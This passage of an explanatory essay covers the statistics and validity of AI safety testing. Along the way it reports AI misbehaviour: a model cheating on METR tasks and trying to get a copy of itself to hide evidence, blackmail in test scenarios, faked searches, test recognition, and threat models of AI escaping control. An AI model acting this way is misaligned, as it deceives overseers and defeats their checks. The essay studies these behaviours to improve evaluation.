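An assistant that hardly ever fails can pass in a few hundred runs, while one that is only just within the tolerance needs thousands. A common formula for the number of runs that gives an even chance of passing is

n ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (t − p)²

where p is the rate the company expects, t is the tolerance, and 1.645 comes from the normal distribution. With p at 0.8% and t at 1%, this gives about 5,400 runs. The exact answer is about 6,700, and with 5,400 runs the chance of passing is only about 41%. The formula is too optimistic because it uses the amount of random variation at 0.8%, whereas the company has to rule out a rate of 1%, at which the number of failures varies more.

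This normal approximation is least accurate in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it gives a margin of error of zero when a system never fails, however few runs there were. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one.

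The company recorded 80 failures in 10,000 ten-turn conversations. This gives an upper bound of 0.96% on the failure rate, so its claim holds at that length. At 20 turns, the limit the company chose, it recorded 100 failures. The measured rate is exactly 1.0%, but the upper bound is about 1.2%, so the claim is still unproven at that limit.

The company should fix the number of runs in advance and report every test. If it kept repeating the 299-run test on an assistant with a failure rate of 1%, it would more likely than not get a clean result within 14 attempts.

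Readers also need to know the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined AI developers' published results, notes that a failure rate reported as 0% without the number of runs or a rounding rule does not show that nothing failed. Four failures in 1,000 runs is 0% when rounded to the nearest percent. Even if none of 20 runs failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

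### Variations of one prompt

All these figures assume independent runs. Suppose the company gets to 299 runs by writing 13 questions about doses and wording each in 23 ways. If the assistant answers one version of the ibuprofen question correctly, it will probably answer the other 22 correctly too, so those 22 runs add little evidence.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two versions of the same question are no more likely to share an outcome than two unrelated questions, and 1 if all the versions of a question always succeed or fail together. With n runs in clusters of m, the number of independent runs they are worth is roughly

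n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator of this fraction is the design effect. If ρ is 0.5, the company's design effect is 1 + 22 × 0.5, or 12. Its 299 runs then give about as much information as 25 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 12% instead of 1%. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), putting this reduced number into the usual formulas is only a first approximation, but it's much more accurate than using the full number of runs.

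Published tests vary widely in how much clustering affects them. Two of the examples in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) are reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, which ask several questions about each passage. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) studied sycophancy in Google's Gemini models by putting the same 350 prompts to different models under different conditions. Its 8,830 responses were equivalent to only about 1,700 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance test, generated about 45 questions from each rule.

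| Test | What the questions in a cluster share | How many times too narrow the usual margin of error is |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | A passage | 1.1 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | A prompt | 2.3 |
| DROP | A passage | 3 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | A maintenance rule | 6 |

A wider margin doesn't always change the conclusion. The main effects in *The Granularity Gap* kept the same direction after the correction.

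To make the correction, the tester labels each run with its source, such as the original question or template, and calculates the margin of error from the differences between sources. This works badly with few sources. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction gave misleading margins in small tests. If every run has the same outcome, as in a clean test, the tester can't estimate ρ from those runs and has to use earlier systems or a pilot. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

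It is usually better to avoid the problem by writing more questions. That study compared ways of building a 100-problem mathematics test from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.6 percentage points with 100 templates used once each, 3.9 with 50 used twice, 6.4 with 20 used five times, and 9.1 with 10 used ten times. Adding problems to each template, from five to ten, reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

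### Many prompts or many repeats

A tester with a fixed budget can try many different prompts (breadth) or run the same prompt many times (depth). For estimating an overall failure rate, breadth is nearly always better. If a tester runs n independent questions K times each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/K) / n

where B is the variation between questions and W is the average variation between repeated answers to the same question. Repeats reduce only W, while more questions reduce both. Miller works through a case in which the questions range evenly from those a model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, but asking twice as many questions halves it. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In an experiment with the general-knowledge test MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines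 Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributed about 80% of the variance to differences between questions, and its method therefore spent the budget on more questions first.

Depth instead measures how reliably the system handles one particular prompt. Suppose two versions of the medicines assistant both fail in 0.8% of conversations. One always gives a wrong dose for 8 medicines in 1,000, and the other gets each medicine wrong 0.8% of the time. Only repeated runs on each medicine can distinguish them. The company could then make the first version safe by blocking those eight medicines.

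A single run is often a fair guide to how a model usually responds. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three responses did so for 95%. But a model can respond safely to a prompt in most runs and still fail often enough to matter when thousands of people send that prompt.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, built a method around depth called Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing. The name comes from factories' practice of running products under severe conditions to bring out hidden faults. Broadwater took five prompts from each detailed risk category of the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, about 225 in all, and put them to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. One stage imitated an ordinary benchmark,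 with three runs per prompt. The next used many more and also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is:

| Stage | Temperature | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark | 0 | 3 |
| Repeated sampling | 0 | 100 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.5 | 50 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.8 | 20 |

With three runs per prompt, the average failure rate was 14.4%, and 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures. Three models failed in about 7–11% of runs and the fourth in 31.9%. With more runs, models occasionally failed on some prompts that had looked safe, and models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to twofold. Most estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 runs. In a separate calibration with Gemma alone, the failure rate was 5.5% even at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, and rose to 7.6% at 1.0.

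Broadwater concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate the failure rate, which doesn't follow. Three runs give a noisy estimate of a prompt's failure rate, but the errors cancel out over many prompts. More runs do raise the chance of seeing at least one failure. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, three runs will miss the problem 94% of the time, and 100 runs will miss it 13% of the time. The method also treats every repeat as an independent trial. That is reasonable for one prompt's failure rate, but 22,500 runs of 225 prompts provide much less evidence about other prompts than 22,500 independent runs would, particularly as the failures were concentrated in a small share of the prompts.

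Reports of repeated runs should therefore state what was counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a system card in which a model failed on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses to each. This rate is per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been bad. Scoring the same responses repeatedly does not replace more runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one AI judge gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes.

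### From a stress test to ordinary use

When the company tested conversations about children's medicines, 12% contained an unsupported dose. If 2% of real conversations are about children's medicines, those failures would occur in about 0.24% of all conversations (2% × 12%). The 12% is the failure rate for parents and doesn't measure the rate for other users.

The conversion is harder when testers choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures, since nobody knows how often such prompts occur. OpenAI has published figures that show the size of the gap. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compare failure rates in ordinary ChatGPT use with those on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

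| Type of content | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Unsafe per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

No single factor converts stress-test rates into rates in use. Violence looks much worse than sexual content in the stress test but is about one-eighth as common in use. Help with non-violent wrongdoing occurred in use but did not appear in the stress test.

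### When an average is the wrong standard

If the company knows how common each condition is, it can weight the failure rates by exposure. Suppose that after launch, 90% of conversations last about ten turns, 9% about 40 and 1% about 80. With the failure rates from the sweep, the average is

0.90 × 0.8% + 0.09 × 1.5% + 0.01 × 3.2% = 0.89%

This is below the 1% tolerance, although the longest conversations fail at more than three times that rate. The estimate's 95% upper bound is about 1.02%, so the true rate may exceed the tolerance. If the share of 80-turn conversations rose from 1% to 6%, replacing the shortest ones, the average would exceed 1% even if the assistant did not change.

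The average is still the right figure for some decisions. Of every 887 failures, 720 come from ten-turn conversations and 32 from 80-turn ones. If the company has time for one improvement and wants to prevent as many wrong doses as possible, it should probably work on short conversations.

It is the wrong standard when the company has promised something about each condition. It can also hide a high failure rate for one group, as in the earlier train example. Here that group might be people with complicated illnesses, who may have the longest conversations.

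For some failures, even a tiny average rate is too high. If an assistant recommends a fatal dose in one conversation in a million, it will do so about ten times in ten million conversations, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 22,000. A developer needs to know about such failures before launch, when testing a million conversations may be impractical.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

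Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They rely on the fact that a prompt with no visible failures can still have a small probability of causing one. They call this its elicitation probability, and it varies from prompt to prompt. The method extends the pattern among the most dangerous prompts in the test to the larger number in use:

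1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt, either by running it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line between the logarithm of that share and the score.
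5. To forecast the most dangerous of n prompts, extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of the share falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises.

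Here is an invented example. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the fitted line puts the top 1% at an elicitation probability of 0.1% or more, and the top 0.1% at 1% or more. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln p by two-thirds:

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Expected probability for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
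| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

The tester observes the first two rows and forecasts the others. The tester can also use the same line to forecast how many prompts will exceed a chosen danger level, or the chance that at least one of n prompts will produce a harmful answer. That chance can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, it was that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough for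 a developer who needs to know whether a failure will occur once a week or once in several years.

The method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes. They suggest getting suitable prompts from records of past use or a small trial launch, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. The straight line could also bend beyond the last observed point. Their largest set had 100,000 prompts, so a forecast for a billion would go far beyond what they checked.

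### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent real conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast for real use, and the same graders check it after release. Because the messages come from real users, the new model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

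The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted it in 7 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts misses were on extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so they gave no direction. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

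The team also compared the simulation with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but a developer does not know in advance which categories those will be. The team had revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, but before looking at the outcomes.

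OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Like the extreme-value method, the simulation assumes that future use will resemble past use. Williams and colleagues measured how much this mattered by replaying conversations from before and after GPT-5.4's release. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 from the WildChat collection. The average error was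 a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations, so even old conversations were fairly informative. These results cover a series of similar chatbots, and the team warns that they do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Unlike the extreme-value method, the simulation does not extrapolate to rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and presents it as an addition to stress tests. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include more of the dangerous conversations and then weight the results by how common those conversations are in real use.

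The medicines company could replay conversations from its pilot, but this method regenerates only one reply, and the company's tolerance applies to whole conversations. It would need a simulated user to continue each conversation. If the company recruited only adults asking about their own medicines, the pilot also contains no parents asking about their children's, so replaying it cannot show how often such parents will use the system after launch.

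## Whether a test result carries over to real use

A failure rate can be accurate for a test but wrong for the product. The test may be too easy for the system, or its scoring too crude. The model may detect that it is being tested. The scenario may be so contrived that nothing like it happens in practice, or the developer may have trained the model until it passed. Some of the most important conditions are too dangerous to test. More runs don't fix these problems, because every run has the same flaw.

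### Tests have limits too

If an AI system can do nearly everything in a test, the test can't measure how much more it can do, just as a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms gives the same reading for everyone heavier than that. Developers often argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of something dangerous, and only a test that the model can fail will support that argument.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run into this ceiling repeatedly. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model would complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them METR pays skilled people to do the same work and times those who succeed. It then fits a curve much like the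 one for the medicines assistant's failure rates:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = b × ln(H / L)

Here s is the probability that the model succeeds, L is the time the task takes a person, H is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the right-hand side is zero and s is 50%.

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours, and a model succeeds at 80% of them. Its odds of success on those tasks are 4 to 1, so H is 16 × 4^(1/b), which is 64 hours if b is 1 and 256 hours if b is 0.5. The tester has to estimate b from shorter tasks, where the two curves are close together. On one-hour tasks they predict success rates of 98% and 94%, which are hard to tell apart without many tasks.

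In May 2026, when METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The problem had begun earlier. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it can't, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models approached the suite's ceiling. Correcting one mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. In any test, if two reasonable ways of analysing the same runs give very different answers, the system has probably gone past what the test can measure.

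The difference was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic test software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
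|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

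METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often Sol does a job as instructed. But Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating, so the resulting figure of 11.3 hours could understate its ability. A claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous shouldn't depend on that figure alone. METR based its conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

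When a model nearly completes a test, the result can still set a lower limit on its ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well Astra does without writing out its reasoning, on a test suite it nearly completed. The estimated time horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, a range too wide to be much use for planning. But the team's earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and even the low end of the range is above that.

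Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but people have to spend much longer on each task to establish how difficult it is. METR published one such test on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on evaluations of public models. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, from The Information, that the latest models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

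Doublings of a time horizon may not all represent the same improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every time horizon, particularly when a suite grows to include longer tasks.

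### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Even within its range, a test measures only the kind of task it contains. Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR acknowledges that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered closer to real work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is out of date.

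The November update added open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in one of them, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI has measured something closer to everyday work, namely how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimates:

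| Human work the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A model with a time horizon of a working week should succeed on well over half of the tasks that take a person less than a day. Agents at OpenAI succeeded on about a third of such tasks. The type of work also made a big difference. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

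Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like these show time horizons badly mislead people about what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. Some of the gap arises because the people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knew the project would be quicker, so a task that takes a week by METR's measure may take only a few days by OpenAI's. METR has also said that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's job. Naam's criticism therefore applies more to forecasters who extend METR's curve to all work than to the measurement itself. The level of performance did not carry over to OpenAI's real tasks, but the direction of the trend did, since success on those tasks roughly doubled or better in seven months.

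Safety tests have the same weakness, and fewer people have checked them against real use. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, and 166 (79%) relied mainly or wholly on pass rates. Only 72 stated which risks they covered. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction. A pass rate is a proxy for harm, and Yu and colleagues warn that halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the damage it does. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how common each situation is, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

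The medicines company also uses a proxy, a program that searches the transcripts for unsupported doses. The program might detect "800 milligrams" but miss "take four of the small white ones". It found 80 failures in 10,000 ten-turn conversations. If it misses one failure in five, there were actually 100, and the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.8%. To check, pharmacists would have to read conversations that the program had passed. At that miss rate, about 1 in 500 of these would contain a missed dose, so the pharmacists would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Reading that many is tedious, but much more useful than running another 10,000 conversations through the same faulty program.

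### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Claude Opus 4 looked safer in the blackmail test, while GPT-6 Astra looked more dangerous when its output justified an attack on the grounds that the model was in a simulation.

The measured failure rate is a mixture. If a model takes a share q of the runs for tests, then

measured rate = q × p(test) + (1 − q) × p(real)

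where p(test) is its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test and p(real) is its rate when it thinks the situation is real. For Opus 4, going by what it said about the blackmail scenario, p(test) was 6.5% and p(real) was 55.1%. At those rates, a test that the model recognised 90% of the time would give a failure rate of about 11%, and one it recognised 10% of the time would give about 50%. Neither the model nor the temptation would have changed. In ordinary use, q should be close to zero, so p(real) is the figure that matters.

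Testers can't measure q from the transcripts alone, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility without acting on it. Comparing runs by what the model said is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because the runs in which it called the situation real may have differed in other ways. A better design assigns the cue at random. For example, half the runs could include realistic clutter such as old emails and half-finished files, while the other half have a folder containing only what the plot requires. If the failure rate differs between the two halves, something about realism is affecting behaviour, whatever the model says.

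In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment. METR had focused on the model's abilities and did not estimate how much this awareness changed its behaviour. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

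This somewhat reassured METR, because Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught it, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

METR names evidence beyond test transcripts that could help show whether a model that behaves well in tests is hiding something. If the transcripts were the only evidence, a developer could fairly complain that any result would count against its model, since good behaviour would be treated as concealment and bad behaviour as proof that the model is unsafe. One other piece of evidence is whether the developer penalised a model for bad thoughts in its written reasoning, which could teach it to stop writing them down. OpenAI says it avoids this. Another is extensive monitoring of how the model behaves when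 used inside the company. METR concludes that an outside tester can't settle the question with the usual pre-release tests and needs deep access to the developer's systems.

A test can also avoid the problem by starting from real conversations, as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation does. This works for chat but is harder for an agent that needs a whole working environment. It also can't cover situations that have never come up, which are the ones where people most want to know what a capable model would do.

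### Contrived scenarios

A scenario can be realistic enough to fool the model and still be unlikely. The best-known criticism of such tests is in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025), which compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In one anecdote from the ape research, the chimpanzee Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan, which could have been a new compound word or separate signs for two things in view. Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that the teachers had prompted many of the signs.

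Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in work on scheming. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often run no control condition, lack a clear theory of what scheming is, and describe a model's output in terms such as "wanting" and "pretending" that the evidence does not justify. A model that follows a strong hint in its instructions may only be continuing the story it was given.

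A scenario can be contrived in two ways. It can be rare, in which case the measured rate p(c) may be correct but the scenario's exposure w(c) is tiny. Or it can be leading, meaning it contains hints that the real situation would not. The measured rate then applies to a condition that may never occur.

Rarity is the less serious fault. If the situation in the blackmail test came up in one task in ten million, a model that blackmailed 96% of the time would still do so about 96 times in a billion tasks. Developers whose models carry out that many tasks can't dismiss a result just because the scenario is rare, but they do need to estimate how rare it is.

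A leading scenario is harder to defend, but testers can check how much its hints affected the result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that once researchers have found a worrying behaviour in an AI system, they can test a huge number of variations to isolate the cause. Nobody could do that with the chimpanzee Washoe. If the behaviour disappears when the tester deletes one suggestive sentence, the critics were right about that scenario. If it survives in a milder form, as some of Astra's attacks did after an explicit rule against them, hints can't be the whole explanation.

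Some of the best evidence against the criticism comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents in security exercises attacked real organisations, and nobody had designed those situations to elicit the attacks. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR also came from its own use of the model. These cases support the view that models sometimes exceed their limits without a contrived scenario. They don't show that the models had lasting hidden goals, the stronger claim that Summerfield and colleagues mostly objected to.

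### Training on the test

Developers run safety tests throughout training. If a snapshot of the model fails, they change something and test again, and when nearly everything passes, they release the model. A good final score is therefore partly a product of the procedure, since they would have kept changing the model until it got one.

This can happen without any training on the test. If the medicines company tried 14 system prompts and released whichever passed the 299-conversation test, that prompt could have passed by luck, just as a single prompt could if the company kept repeating the test on it. A larger test would mostly solve this problem, because luck matters less with more runs.

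Training or adjusting a system on the test cases is worse, because repeating the test on them will then never reveal the problem. The company's engineers try each new filter on the 200 saved failures, of which the original filter missed 80. Suppose that after a month of adjustments, the filter misses only 10, or 5%. Retrieval lets through failures in 2% of conversations, so the engineers expect the complete assistant to fail in 0.1% of them (2% × 5%). They then collect 200 new failures, and the filter misses 50, or 25%, which raises the expected failure rate to 0.5%. This is still better than the 0.8% of conversations in which the complete assistant failed with the original filter, but the improvement is much smaller than the engineers expected from the saved failures.

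A model that passes a test used to guide its training may be the one the developer wanted, but it may instead have learned to behave well only in situations like those in the test, or to recognise tests and behave well only during them. The results would be the same in all three cases, so even many good scores are weak evidence of good behaviour in real use unless the report also includes what a bad model would have scored.

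Developers should still act on failures. A carmaker that redesigns its brakes after failing a braking test usually ends up with better brakes, because the physics of braking is much the same on other roads. Developers can't assume that a correction to a language model will carry over, so they have to measure whether it does.

The usual remedy is to guide training with one set of tests and hold back a second set until the end. If the model fails the second set, however, the developer will presumably try to fix it, and then that set has guided training too. Each held-back test therefore gives its best evidence only once. A developer can make the held-back tests last longer by using some of them rarely, or by asking an outside organisation to write and keep the final set. The held-back tests also need to come from a different source, with different scenarios and writers, because a model that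 has learned one author's style of test may do well on everything that author writes.

Another approach is to use a red team, meaning people or programs that look for new failures each time instead of repeating a fixed list. This helps, but a developer that keeps training until the red team finds nothing has selected a model that this particular team can't break.

Published tests can also leak into the training data by accident, since developers train models on much of the internet. Yu and colleagues recommend checking for such contamination and tracking whether a test stays valid over time. For a buyer, the most useful thing a developer can publish is a list of which tests influenced training and which did not, with the scores on each. A large gap between the two sets of scores would be a bad sign.

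### When nobody can run the real test

The remaining problem concerns systems powerful enough to do catastrophic harm. In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". His argument has four steps:

1. At some point, people will rely on an advanced AI's motivations for their safety. The AI will have options that could let it escape human control, and people will be counting on it to reject them.
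2. Nobody can check directly that it will reject them, because giving it a real option of that kind creates the very risk the test is about.
3. If the AI does take control, people can't correct the mistake and try again.
4. Developers therefore have to train and test the AI on safe inputs and get good behaviour on dangerous ones the first time.

The stated domain D has to include conditions that can never enter the measured domain M before people depend on how the system behaves in them. Even after a success, each move to a new set of dangerous inputs is another first try, though Carlsmith thinks that getting the first one right would be meaningful evidence for the method.

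He doesn't think the argument shows that the task is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although he has never run the experiment. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. The AI also has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every possible one. What makes AI harder, in his view, is five further difficulties:

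- People may be unable to judge the AI's behaviour even on safe inputs, for instance when its work is too complicated to follow. They may then reward it for lying or cheating.
- Even when they can recognise bad behaviour, they may be unable to train it away. Developers still can't make models reliably resist attempts to get round their safeguards.
- Some safe inputs are unavailable. Nobody can show a model convincing proof that someone has cured cancer, or train it on thousands of tasks that each take months.
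- The AI may be actively working against the tests.
- Its internal reasoning is difficult to understand.

The third difficulty grows as AI systems become more capable. An AI that is very good at manipulating people may be dangerous to talk to at all, so fewer tests are safe to run as the need for testing increases.

Each of the first three steps can be disputed. A developer could deny the first by restricting what the AI can do, so that its motivations matter less. This is plausible for a medicines assistant but much less so for an AI that runs a company's computer systems. A tester could challenge the second by offering the AI a fake opportunity to take control in a sealed environment, but this gives good evidence only if the AI believes the opportunity is real, which is the most difficult form of the evaluation awareness problem. The third can be disputed because some failures may be only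 partial. The agents that attacked real organisations in July 2026 did limited damage, and developers learned from it. But small failures are evidence about large ones only if the AI does not deliberately wait for a better chance.

Carlsmith's own approach begins with getting an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs and preventing it from faking good behaviour. He argues that developers would then face a more ordinary scientific problem. The AI might still behave differently on dangerous inputs in ways they hadn't foreseen, but it would not be hiding this, and they could study how its behaviour changes between two sets of safe inputs. He leaves open whether that would be enough.

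### Testing the method where the answer is known

Engineers have long tested parts under conditions that resemble real use. To learn whether a rocket part will work in space, they put it in a vacuum chamber and shake it rather than launch a series of rockets. AI researchers can use a similar testbed to check whether their method for making or recognising safe systems works on an easier problem where they know the answer. They test the method because no one can check whether a particular system is safe.

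| What people want to know | Testbed with a known answer | What has to be similar |
|---|---|---|
| Will a model trained to be honest on questions people can check stay honest on ones they can't? | Train it only on questions a child could check, then test it on ones that need a specialist | The increase in difficulty has to put the same kind of strain on the training |
| Can a tool find a model's hidden aims? | One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another team looks for it | The planted behaviour has to be as hard to find as one that developed by itself |
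| Will the people supervising an AI notice if it secretly breaks rules? | Train an AI to break a harmless rule without being caught, and tell only some of the staff | The AI has to be as able, and try as hard, as the one they are worried about |

A testbed is good evidence only if whatever would make a method fail on the real problem can also make it fail on the easier test problem. For example, a search tool might find planted behaviours very well because the people who planted them all used short, simple triggers. The tool could then do worse in real use, where behaviours may not have such triggers.

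Researchers can guard against this by varying everything that should not matter. If a training method produces honesty that carries over from easy questions to hard ones, the honesty should also carry over from history to chemistry and from English to Welsh. If it carries over in only one of these cases, the researchers have misunderstood why the method works. The difference between the training and test questions also has to be large enough. A method that carries over from school questions to university ones gives some reason for optimism about slightly harder questions, but much less about questions that no human can answer.

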